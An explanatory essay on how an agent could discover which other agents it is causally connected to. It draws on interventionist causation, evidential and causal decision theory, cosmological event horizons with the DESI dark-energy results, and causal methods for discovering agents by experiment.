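# How an agent could find out which other agents it is causally connected to

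## What it means for two agents to be causally connected

Two agents are causally connected when at least one of them can influence the other. This matters when someone needs to know whom an action will affect. A cook who salts a soup knows that it will affect whoever eats it. This is harder to know when the other party is very far away, hidden, or not known to exist. Two fields have taken up these harder cases. Decision theory is the study of how to choose rationally, and anthropics is the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and see what they see.

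Here, an agent is a system that would choose differently if its actions had different consequences. For example, a commuter who learns that a toll has doubled takes another road. A falling rock follows the same path whatever it will hit, so it is not an agent, though it can influence one.

### Influence as what an intervention would change

Philosophers who explain causes through manipulation hold that A influences B if changing A from outside, and letting everything else respond, would change B. They call the outside change an intervention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a quantity X to the value x, to distinguish this from observing that X has that value. For example, a falling barometer often comes before a storm, so observing a low reading raises the probability of a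 storm, and P(storm | low) is greater than P(storm). Forcing the reading low doesn't change that probability, so P(storm | do(low)) equals P(storm). This is because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather, and a reading set by hand no longer depends on air pressure.

A change made "from outside" has to meet certain conditions. If we want to test whether Ann's vote influences Ben's, we could let a coin toss decide how Ann votes. Applied to this case, the conditions that the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set for a clean intervention are that the coin alone determines Ann's vote, that it affects Ben only through her vote, if at all, that nothing that influences Ben by another path also influences the coin toss, and that the other influences on Ben stay the same. A drug trial shows why the coin must not affect Ben by another path. Patients given an inert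 drug may still recover because someone is treating them, so the experimenter improves their health by handing out the pills, even though the drug has no effect. Similarly, Ben might switch his vote because he saw a stranger tampering with Ann's ballot.

This account explains one causal notion in terms of others, as critics have long complained, but the circularity is not vicious. To check that the coin toss was clean, one needs to know about the coin's own links to Ann and Ben, which are separate from the disputed link between the two votes. People do learn about unknown causes by experiment, which would be impossible if they had to know about the disputed link first.

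The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out. No one can move the Moon, but we can say that its pull causes the tides because we can work out from theory what would happen if it moved. A claim that some remote civilisation influences the Earth has a definite meaning in the same way. The definition also counts omissions as causes. A gardener who fails to water a plant is among the causes of its death, since the plant would have lived if something had made her water it. Accounts on which a cause must pass energy or momentum to its effect along an unbroken path do not count the gardener as a cause. The broader definition is more useful to an agent asking whom her choices affect, because those people include the ones she could have helped but did not.

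A causal connection between two agents is a connection between particular facts about them. Ann's act may change Ben's income without changing any of his choices, so a complete description of their connection includes what would change.

### Four ways for two agents to be related

Influence between two agents can run in one direction only, as when a dead novelist influences her readers. It can also run both ways, usually by turns, as when two people exchange letters. An agent can change things for someone else through outgoing influence, and it learns about others through incoming influence. A person may therefore be able to help people without ever hearing of them, or learn a great deal about people she has no way to help.

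Two agents' behaviour can also be correlated when neither influences the other, because something in the past shaped both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause. In his example, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants and tend to fall ill on the same nights. Suppose the food is tainted one time in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 when it is tainted and 0.1 when it is not. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that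 one actor is ill doesn't help us predict whether the other is. If someone made the leading man ill by other means, the leading lady's risk would stay at 17%, which is what it means to say that his illness does not influence hers.

The best-known problem for the principle is the behaviour of entangled particles in quantum mechanics. The principle is also limited to frequencies in the world, and one event can be evidence of another even when their frequencies are not correlated. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, the philosopher Reuben Stern describes someone in New Orleans who is sure that rain there is not causally connected to air pollution in Shanghai. Two meteorologists have issued forecasts for both cities, and one of them is right about everything. The first puts the chances of rain and bad air at 0.8 each, and the second puts both at 0.4. Seeing rain in New Orleans is a reason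 to trust the first forecaster, and therefore to expect bad air in Shanghai. If the two forecasters were equally credible beforehand, the probability of bad air rises from 60% to about 67%.

Two agents' choices are correlated when one agent's choice is evidence that the other chooses the same way, whether or not either influences the other. For example, a person who does not know how often people like her keep promises learns a little about it by seeing whether she keeps her own, and this gives her evidence about people she has never met.

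### Two rules for choosing

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. To evaluate an act A, she multiplies the value of the outcome in each possible state of the world S by P(S | A), the probability of that state given that she performs A, and adds up the results. This gives sensible advice to a student deciding whether to study for an exam, since she is more likely to pass given that she studies. But an act can also make a state more probable by being evidence for it, without causing it. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, another head becomes more likely, though the first toss does not affect the second. The philosopher David Lewis complained that in certain cases a theory of this kind recommends "managing the news" about matters over which the agent has no control.

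Causal decision theory (CDT) is the remedy that he and others proposed. An agent who follows it chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several ways of working this out. Lewis's own begins with what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She gives each hypothesis K a probability, asks how good the act would be if K were true, and takes the average:

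EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

The probabilities P(K) stay the same whichever act she considers, because nothing she does now alters which hypothesis is true. Such an agent needs an opinion about who is causally connected to her before she can evaluate any act. If she assigns zero probability to the hypothesis that her act affects some distant person, any good or harm she does that person adds nothing to the sum.

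### One game against three opponents

The kind of link between two agents can matter a great deal, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In it, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own points.

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for her, 5 for him |
| **She defects** | 5 for her, 0 for him | 2 each |

Her move always affects how many points he gets, but whether it also affects his choice depends on how the game is set up. Since she cares only about her own points, only the effect on his choice matters to her.

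In the first case, he is a stranger in another room who chooses without knowing her move. Their choices don't influence each other and aren't correlated. If he cooperates with probability p, she can expect 3p points from cooperating and 3p + 2 from defecting. Defecting is worth two points more whatever p is, so both theories recommend it.

Now suppose he sees her move before making his own, so that her choice can influence his but his cannot influence hers. If he copies her move nine times in ten, cooperating earns her an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and defecting earns her 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, so both theories recommend cooperating. But her choice influences his only if he has some motive besides his own points, such as a reputation to protect or a liking for fair dealing. Without one, he would defect whatever she did, taking 5 points over 3 or 2 over 0, and she would do better to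 defect too.

In the last version, the players are again in separate rooms and neither learns the other's move in time, but they think alike, perhaps because they are twins with the same schooling. Neither choice influences the other, but both have a common cause. Suppose that whichever choice she makes, he makes the same one with probability 0.9. A follower of EDT cooperates because her expected payoffs are the same as in the previous game, 2.7 for cooperating and 2.3 for defecting. A follower of CDT defects, reasoning as she did with the stranger that her move doesn't affect her twin's and that defecting earns her two more points whatever he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports defecting, on the grounds that cooperating here is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to bring one about.

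One objection to that verdict is that twins who reason this way usually get 2 points each, while twins who cooperate usually get 3. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) held that defecting is still rational, however alike the players are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because neither player's choice affects what the other does. He also thought the case could not be dismissed as a fantasy, because such dilemmas are common and another person in the same predicament is the nearest thing most people have to a replica of themselves. He considered the puzzle equivalent to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. EDT recommends cooperating only when the players are similar enough, and the payoffs determine how similar they must be. Below that threshold, both theories recommend defecting.

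The dispute between EDT and CDT may be more about what a choice is than about rationality. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that a person deciding should regard her own decision as an intervention. Her decision would then come from outside the causes that shaped her and her twin, so it would be no evidence about him. A follower of EDT who saw her choice this way would defect, just as a follower of CDT does. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern is drawn to this proposal but finds gaps in it. A player who knows how well twins match has no reason to think she is the exception, so a defender of the proposal must add that the rules of rational choice apply only to decisions that are free of prior causes in the relevant way. The example of the two meteorologists shows a separate difficulty, which is that even an act with no causal tie to the twin may be evidence about him. Stern's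 solution is to require that someone making a genuine choice already be certain how likely she was to choose each option. She then learns nothing about those chances from her actual choice, so it is no longer evidence about her twin. Stern does not claim to have settled whether human choices meet this strict standard.

### Three questions

In each of these games the player knows which seat she occupies, but people sometimes lack that kind of knowledge. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He knew that somebody was making a mess, but only later realised that he was the shopper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares such a person to someone who has the map but does not know where to put the "you are here" arrow. Self-locating uncertainty means not knowing which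 of several possible observers in the world one is, even if one knows what the world is like.

A player may know every causal link between the agents and still not know which agent she is, and this can affect what she should do. Suppose a building has two identical rooms with a player in each, and each player has her own opponent elsewhere. One room has a camera that shows the player's move to her opponent, who always copies it. The other room has no camera, so the opponent there chooses without seeing the player's move. Each player knows this layout but doesn't know which room she is in. By cooperating, she gains one point if she is in the room with the camera and loses two if she is in the other. A follower of CDT should therefore cooperate only if she thinks the probability that she is in the room with the camera is more than two-thirds.

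An agent who wants to know whom her choices touch thus has three things to find out.

- **Which agents exist?** The stranger in the other room may be a person, a recording or nobody.
- **Which of them are linked to a given position in the world?** The answer has to include the direction of each link. Some links are physically impossible, since the expansion of the universe puts distant places beyond the reach of any signal sent now. A follower of EDT will also want to know about agents whose choices are merely correlated with those made at that position.
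- **Which position is mine?** A complete answer to the other two questions can leave this one open. Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is.

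## How far influence can travel in an expanding universe

No known influence travels faster than light, which limits the agents that can be causally connected to a given location. If the world is a simulation, whoever runs it would not have to obey this limit. The limit seldom matters on Earth, but it matters a great deal between galaxies, because space is expanding and some of the distances between them grow faster than light can cross them.

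### Light cones

Suppose someone lights a beacon on Earth tonight. The future light cone of that event is every place and time that a signal from it could reach at the speed of light or slower. Its past light cone is every place and time from which a signal could have reached it. The name comes from diagrams in which space runs across the page and time runs up it, so that light spreading from the beacon traces a V.

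Each event has its own light cone, so a person has a different one at each moment. If a beacon is lit today, an astronomer ten light-years away can't respond to it in five years, because its light will still be on the way, but she can in fifteen. Ann's choice can influence Ben's only if Ben makes his within the future light cone of hers.

If space did not expand and time had no beginning or end, distance would delay signals but never stop them from arriving. Any two events would also share a region of the future that both could affect, and a region of the past that could have affected both. Our universe meets neither condition.

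### How expansion slows light down

Galaxies outside our own neighbourhood are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Cosmologists describe this expansion with the scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and will equal 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Gravity holds smaller systems together, so the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group will stay bound to the Milky Way.

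To keep track of galaxies in growing space, cosmologists divide each distance by a(t). They call the result the comoving distance, and it stays nearly constant for each galaxy, as if the galaxies were towns on a map whose scale keeps changing. In a short time dt, light crosses a distance c dt of actual space, where c is its speed, but it crosses only c dt/a(t) on the map. Adding up these steps gives the distance it covers over a longer period:

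comoving distance = ∫ c dt / a(t)

All distances below are comoving, so the distance given for a galaxy is its distance today. Light covers less comoving distance each year as the scale factor a(t) grows.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) worked out the resulting limits under ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. In this model, dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps the same density as space grows. Light released at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, would have covered 46.4 billion light-years by now, and would cover 62.9 billion given unlimited time. The difference, 16.5 billion light-years, is the farthest that anything setting out today could reach.

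| Region | Radius (billion light-years) | What lies inside |
|---|---|---|
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | Places that a signal sent from here today could ever reach |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | Places from which a signal could have reached us by now |
| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Places from which a signal could ever reach someone who stays here |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Places that someone who sets out from here could ever see |

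The ultimately observable universe is the largest because a traveller could go almost 16.5 billion light-years in any direction and then see up to 62.9 billion light-years further. No single observer could see all of it. Ord points out that we could conclude that we will never interact with alien life only if humanity were alone in this whole region, not just in the observable universe.

The affectable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the roughly 400 billion in the observable universe, so nobody here can influence most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. Each year its radius shrinks by about a light-year and some three galaxies, around one in five billion, move out of reach, while about 25 new ones come into view. In a billion years, about 20% of the galaxies now within reach will no longer be reachable, and after about 150 billion years only the Local Group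 will remain. Until about 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang, the affectable universe was larger than the observable universe, so an agent could have sent signals that would eventually arrive in galaxies it could not yet see.

The limit of our reach lies somewhat beyond 14.4 billion light-years, the distance at which galaxies recede at the speed of light, though the two are often confused. Light can catch a galaxy past that distance because the expansion also carries the light away from us, so the light's distance from Earth can grow by more than a light-year per year.

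### The test for an event horizon

The edge of the affectable universe, the farthest a signal sent from here today could ever reach, is our event horizon. Cosmologists usually define the event horizon as the distance beyond which nothing that happens today will ever be visible here. The two distances are equal because light leaving today covers the same comoving distance (distance with the expansion of space factored out) in either direction.

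Some expanding universes have no event horizon. According to George Ellis and Jean-Philippe Uzan's *Causal structures in inflation* (2014), an event horizon exists if and only if the integral of dt/a(t) from now to the end of time is finite. If the integral grows without limit, a signal sent today will eventually reach any galaxy.

Consider first a universe with flat space that contains only ordinary matter, whose gravity keeps slowing the expansion. Its scale factor grows as t to the power 2/3. If t₀ is its present age, then a(t) = (t/t₀)^(2/3), and light sent now will by time T have covered

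3ct₀ × [(T/t₀)^(1/3) − 1]

The cube root grows slowly but without limit, so the integral diverges and there is no event horizon. With t₀ at 13.8 billion years, light covers about 41 billion light-years by the time the universe is eight times its present age, and about 83 billion when it is 27 times its present age.

Now suppose the expansion is exponential, with a(t) = e^(H(t − t₀)) for some constant rate H. By time T the light has covered

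(c/H) × [1 − e^(−H(T − t₀))]

The exponential term shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches c/H and never exceeds it. Everything farther away than c/H is therefore permanently out of reach. In ΛCDM, distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years, which makes c/H about 17.3 billion light-years. Our actual limit is slightly smaller, at 16.5 billion light-years, because matter still adds to the expansion rate, making it higher now than it will be later.

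More generally, if a(t) grows as t^n, the integral converges only when n is greater than 1, which means the expansion is speeding up. A universe that stops expanding and collapses also has an event horizon, because it ends before light can reach everything.

### Messages, replies and meeting places

The maximum distance between two agents depends on the kind of connection they need. If one only has to influence the other, they can be up to 16.5 billion light-years apart, the farthest that light can still travel.

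Requiring a reply halves the maximum distance. Suppose we send a message today to an agent x billion light-years away. When it arrives, light can travel only another 16.5 − x billion light-years, and the reply has to travel x billion light-years to reach us. So x can be at most 16.5 − x, which means the agent can be at most 8.25 billion light-years away. Any two points inside a sphere of that radius can influence each other.

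If two agents only need to affect the same third place, the limit doubles. Each can send a signal up to 16.5 billion light-years towards the other, so agents up to 33 billion light-years apart can both affect something between them.

These differences matter to an agent who hopes to get something in return. If we and an agent 12 billion light-years away both send signals now, each can influence the other, but neither can receive a reply to its signal. In the prisoner's dilemma where the second player saw and copied the first player's move, cooperating was better for the first player because his response determined her points. If her points have to reach her at home, this exchange only works within 8.25 billion light-years. If she cares about what happens where he is, it can work at up to 16.5 billion light-years, since only her move has to arrive.

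A galaxy 20 billion light-years away is well inside the observable universe but outside the affectable universe. On Ord's figures, the light now reaching us from it left about 2.5 billion years after the Big Bang. A signal from here could have reached the galaxy only if it had left more than about three billion years ago, and nothing that has happened there since then will ever be visible from Earth. As our view of the galaxy approaches that moment in its history, its image will appear to slow down, redden and fade.

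Agents who lived in that galaxy early enough may still influence us, though we cannot influence them, and those who live there now are not causally connected to us. But they are less than 33 billion light-years away, so they and we could both send help or a threat to a galaxy halfway between us. Someone deciding whether her signal would do any good there would also need a view about what these unreachable agents are sending.

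### What makes a difference in practice

These distances are all upper bounds. Ord notes that television broadcasts leaving Earth today will approach the edge of the affectable universe, but by then they may be too faint, and their wavelengths too stretched, for anyone to detect. A spacecraft that could maintain a tenth of the speed of light would get a tenth as far as light and have a thousandth as much matter within its range. Maintaining that speed is difficult because the expansion of space slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes.

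Influence that arrives may also be too weak to matter. In *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain*, Ellis and Stoeger (2010) concluded that the region that has significantly affected conditions around the Earth is far smaller than the one we can see. The matter that became the Milky Way moved slowly, and nearly all of it came from within about 6.5 million light-years, measured in present-day distances. Ellis and Stoeger call this boundary the matter horizon.

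A somewhat larger region helped to arrange that matter. For its first 380,000 years or so, the universe was a hot plasma in which light kept scattering and could not travel far. Pressure waves crossed the plasma at up to about 58% of the speed of light, linking the density of our region to that of others up to about 360 million light-years away. On this account, nothing beyond that distance has had a significant physical effect on our surroundings since the rapid expansion of the first instants. These figures hold if ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, is roughly right.

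Their argument is convincing for gas, stars and planets, whose fate depends on how much matter and energy reaches them. It is less convincing for agents, who can respond to very faint signals. In 1998, light from distant exploding stars persuaded astronomers that the expansion was accelerating. Their telescopes collected negligible energy, but the astronomers would have reached a different conclusion if those stars had looked different, so the stars influenced them on the interventionist definition. An agent who wants to affect someone beyond 360 million light-years would have to rely on a recipient who can respond to such faint signals.

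### Places beyond any test

The opaque plasma also limits what telescopes can see. The oldest light, the cosmic microwave background, comes from a sphere about 45 billion light-years away, and cosmologists call this limit the visual horizon. Ellis and Uzan argue that claims about what lies beyond it are largely untestable. Very large structures could leave faint traces in the microwave background, but they estimate that observations can at best probe scales about 1.15 times that of the visual horizon.

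Some cosmologists argue that the universe should be enormous because measurements show that space is very nearly flat. Ellis and Uzan reply that this argument assumes space continues in the same way far beyond the part we can see, which nobody can check. Most cosmologists still expect the pattern of galaxies to continue there. If it does, that region may contain a great many agents, and they may matter to anthropic reasoning even though no signal will ever pass between them and us.

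Inflation, a hypothetical burst of rapid expansion in the first instants, may have produced even more remote places. In chaotic inflation, one version of the idea, random quantum fluctuations make the burst end at different times in different regions. Each region becomes something like a universe of its own, with no causal contact with the others. Two neighbouring regions could, however, collide early on and leave circles in the microwave background. Ellis and Uzan accept this possibility but think it would reveal very little, because it arises only in some models, would involve only one or two neighbours out of a vast number, and would almost certainly not show whether dark energy has a different strength in the neighbouring region.

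Inflation could also give two agents a common cause even if they are too far apart to have had one since inflation ended. If we count only from the start of ordinary expansion, as Ord does, two agents living today have overlapping past light cones only if they are within about 93 billion light-years of each other, twice the radius of the observable universe. A long enough inflationary period would have put much more distant regions in contact before that expansion began. Agents in those regions could share an early cause with us, though none of our choices could affect them.

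Quantum mechanics may add other places that no signal can reach. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement with two possible results splits the world into two branches, one for each result. Under the standard equations, each branch evolves as though the other were absent, and once the difference between them has spread into their surroundings, no one can in practice recombine them. A person in one branch therefore cannot send a signal to her counterpart in the other, even though they share a past up to the measurement.

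### If dark energy is fading

Ellis and Uzan stress that an agent's event horizon depends on the entire future of the expansion, so no observation at any finite time can detect it. Finding out whether we have one therefore requires forecasting the scale factor a(t), and the largest uncertainty in that forecast is dark energy.

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Dark energy with constant density has w = −1. If w were a constant above −1 and dark energy dominated, the scale factor would grow as t^n, with n = 2/(3(1 + w)). For w = −0.8, n is about 3.3, so the integral still converges and the event horizon remains. At w = −1/3, n falls to 1 and the horizon disappears. If w were below −1, expansion would become infinite within a finite time, tearing apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, and agents could reach others only before then.

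The main evidence against w = −1 comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies. Pressure waves in the early plasma left a preferred spacing between galaxies, and DESI's researchers use this spacing as a ruler to measure how space has expanded. In their March 2025 analysis of three years of data, the expansion is still accelerating, but the acceleration is weakening. Combined with measurements of the microwave background, the data favoured changing dark energy at 3.1σ, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026). If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 tries. Physicists normally wait for 5σ, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries, before they claim a discovery.

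The researchers added measurements of supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance. The result depended on which catalogue of supernovae they used, and it changed again when other teams reanalysed the catalogues.

| Supernova catalogue | With DESI data, 2025 | After reanalysis, as reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 (revised as Union3.1) | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
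| Dark Energy Survey (revised as DES-Dovekie) | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The later figures, which do not all use the same microwave background data, come from *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026). The largest change came when the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its brightness measurements, which weakened the most striking result from odds of about one in 37,000 to about one in 700. But the three catalogues now agree more closely, which makes it harder to blame the signal on one bad catalogue. The significance still depends on the choice of model. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, tried five formulas for how w might change and got significances from 2.1σ to 3.7σ. A June review, *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), also cautions that the significance depends heavily on how researchers select and calibrate the supernovae.

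Other results from 2026 differ on whether dark energy changes over time. In January the Dark Energy Survey published an analysis of all six years of its data. STFC's *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe* quoted a senior member of the survey as saying that the main results support constant dark energy, while Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* reported that constant and changing dark energy fit the expansion equally well. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) described a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae as further evidence of change.

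Experts remain divided over the DESI result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) reports that Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, is "very convinced" by it. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou told Schilling that the team puts the chance of a fluke at one in 50,000, and that he is even more confident that its interpretation is wrong. However unlikely a fluke is, an error in calibration or in the choice of model can still produce a strong signal. DESI's full five-year analysis, due in 2027 according to volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, may help settle the matter. But *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that even an extended DESI survey would reach only 3.9σ when combined with just the microwave background, so a discovery would still depend on supernovae.

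Even a 5σ result would not establish whether we have an event horizon, because it would concern the past and the integral runs over the future. Dark energy might weaken a little and then level off with w at −0.8, in which case the horizon would survive. It might instead fade away and leave matter dominant, so that a(t) eventually grew as t to the power 2/3 and the integral diverged. The galaxy 20 billion light-years away would then be within reach. In the matter-only universe described earlier, a signal sent today would arrive there in about 31 billion years. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and end in a collapse, which would make the integral finite again because it would stop at a finite time.

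If the horizon did vanish, an agent's signals could in principle reach any number of galaxies, but Ord doubts that this would give a civilisation unlimited influence. Most matter may have decayed by the time its travellers arrived. And as long as each planet has some chance, however small, of producing a civilisation, a large enough universe contains others with similar ambitions, and the travellers would eventually meet them on every side.

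## Finding agents and influence by experiment

Most visible galaxies are beyond anyone's influence because space is expanding. A person still has to find out which of the things within reach are agents, and which of those agents respond to what she does. She can experiment nearby by changing something and seeing who behaves differently.

### Why watching is not enough

Two agents' behaviour may match only because they share a common cause, as with the actors who share restaurants or the twins in separate rooms. Watching them for longer doesn't show whether one influences the other, because the common cause keeps producing the same pattern.

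Knowing who acted first doesn't always help either. Some researchers use transfer entropy to look for influence between two series of events. It measures how much the past of one series improves forecasts of the other, beyond what the other's own past provides. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) describes a case where this measure fails. Suppose Ann and Ben each say "yes" or "no" once a minute, always repeating what the other said a minute earlier. Ben repeats Ann, who was repeating him, so each of his answers matches the one he gave two minutes earlier. His own past answers are enough to predict him perfectly, and Ann's add nothing. The transfer entropy is therefore zero, even though Ann and Ben are copying each other.

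In both cases, a coin toss shows whether one agent influences the other. If a coin picks Ann's answer, Ben's next answer changes with the coin. The other twin, however, plays as before when a coin picks one twin's move, because that move no longer depends on anything the twins have in common. This is why measuring a causal effect requires disturbing its source, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes.

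### The mouse and the cheese

The coin shows that Ben's answers depend on Ann's, but an echo would pass the same test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal causal definition that separates agents from echoes. Under this definition, an agent would change its policy, which is its rule for choosing an act from the information available, if its acts had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as a purpose-built plug, but it is not an agent because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

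Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

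pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. An experimenter can now change the ice or the cheese and let the mouse learn the new conditions over many trials.

| Chance of moving as chosen (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Best choice | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left | 0.7 |
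| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right | 0.7 |

A mouse that switches sides to match the table is an agent by this definition. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does equally well in the first row, but its failure to switch in the second row shows that it is not an agent.

The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese for a single trial without warning, even a mouse that can adapt will go to the wrong side, so the experimenter can't tell from the mistake whether the mouse can adapt.

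### From experiments to a graph

The experimenter records the results in a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means direct influence. One arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to its score. Kenton and colleagues then pair each variable with a second one, its mechanism, which describes how the first depends on its inputs. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for the score is where the cheese is placed, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

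To find the arrows, the experimenter fixes every variable except two, changes one of the two, and checks whether the probabilities for the other shift. She repeats this for every pair and for every combination of fixed values. A puzzle in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) shows why she has to fix the rest. A general wants to send a one-bit message through two lieutenants, one of whom leaks to the enemy. He gives them different bits to send a 1 and the same bit to send a 0, choosing at random between the two possible pairs in each case. The recipient reads the message by comparing the bits, but the enemy sees only one bit and so learns nothing about the message.

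Suppose the general sends 1s and 0s equally often, and an experimenter replaces one lieutenant's bit with a coin toss. Changing that bit always reverses the recipient's reading, but the recipient reads a 1 half the time whichever way the coin lands, so the bit appears to have no influence. If the experimenter also fixes the other lieutenant's bit at 0, the reading always equals the bit she is varying, which reveals the link.

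This procedure yields arrows from the ice and the cheese's placement to the mouse's decision rule. Such arrows indicate an agent. In a system without agents, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, just as widening the pipe doesn't change the rock.

### From the graph to a game

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, so the experimenter still has to work out what it is after. She can do this by cutting arrows. If she stops the mouse's position from affecting the score, which is whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that understands this will stop adapting to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means. The score has no outgoing arrows to cut, and the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese is placed as long as its choice makes a difference. When she stops the choice from affecting the position, this response stops too, which confirms that the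 mouse was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks terminal. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of something an agent values for its own sake to that agent's decision rule. The experimenter can therefore label the variable at the arrow's start as a utility and the variable at its end as a decision. She assigns decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows to the same agent, and labels all other variables as chance. The result is a game of the kind that decision theorists usually take as given, with the players and their aims identified by experiment.

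The procedure can also find more than one agent. In a common machine learning design, one component, the actor, picks the action that another component, the critic, rates highest, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the rewards that follow. The procedure finds two agents with different aims if the graph includes both components' variables, but only one agent, pursuing the reward, if a coarser graph leaves out the critic's ratings.

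### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct game under five assumptions.

- Every agent has at least one decision that affects something it values, and agents don't share utilities in a way that joins their parts of the graph.
- Every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation, given what the others do.
- An agent that is indifferent between several policies always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
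- Only decision rules adapt for the sake of their consequences.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its inputs in any way she likes, and the agents learn of the change.

If she can't rely on all of these, she can still find the decisions as long as her graph includes something the agent cares about, or a step on the way to it, she can change which policy is best, and the agent can respond to that change. She may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

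Because the procedure requires agents to have separate utilities, it merges a person and a robot assistant into a single agent if both pursue exactly the same goal. It can also miss an agent whose choice benefits that agent only by changing someone else's policy. Suppose Ann does favours for Ben, and her only benefit is that Ben, knowing her habits, treats her better. Her favours affect his welfare directly but affect her own only through his decision rule, so the procedure classifies them as chance. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for agents who make threats, keep promises or build reputations.

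Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. An experimenter who studies an ambassador but leaves out the ministry that writes her instructions will conclude that the ambassador makes the decisions, because her conduct adapts whenever the ministry's does.

### Later objections

Some later work, such as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), bases its account of agency on this definition. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues were inspired by the paper that gave the definition, but objected that it does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse's situation can be drawn as a graph with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the graph with them. The researchers also thought that agency comes in degrees, whereas the procedure only classifies something as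 an agent or not.

Their alternative measures how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. In their version of the example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see where it is. For each level of success at getting cheese, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it and use that as a model of the mouse. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the mouse than blind guessing. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is equally hard to explain as an accident.

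This measure is easier to apply, but it lacks the main advantage of the earlier test. A score based on a system's past behavior can't distinguish a mouse that adapts from a device built to make the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues say the main drawback of their measure is that it doesn't carry over to new conditions, and they suggest computing it under interventions as a possible remedy.

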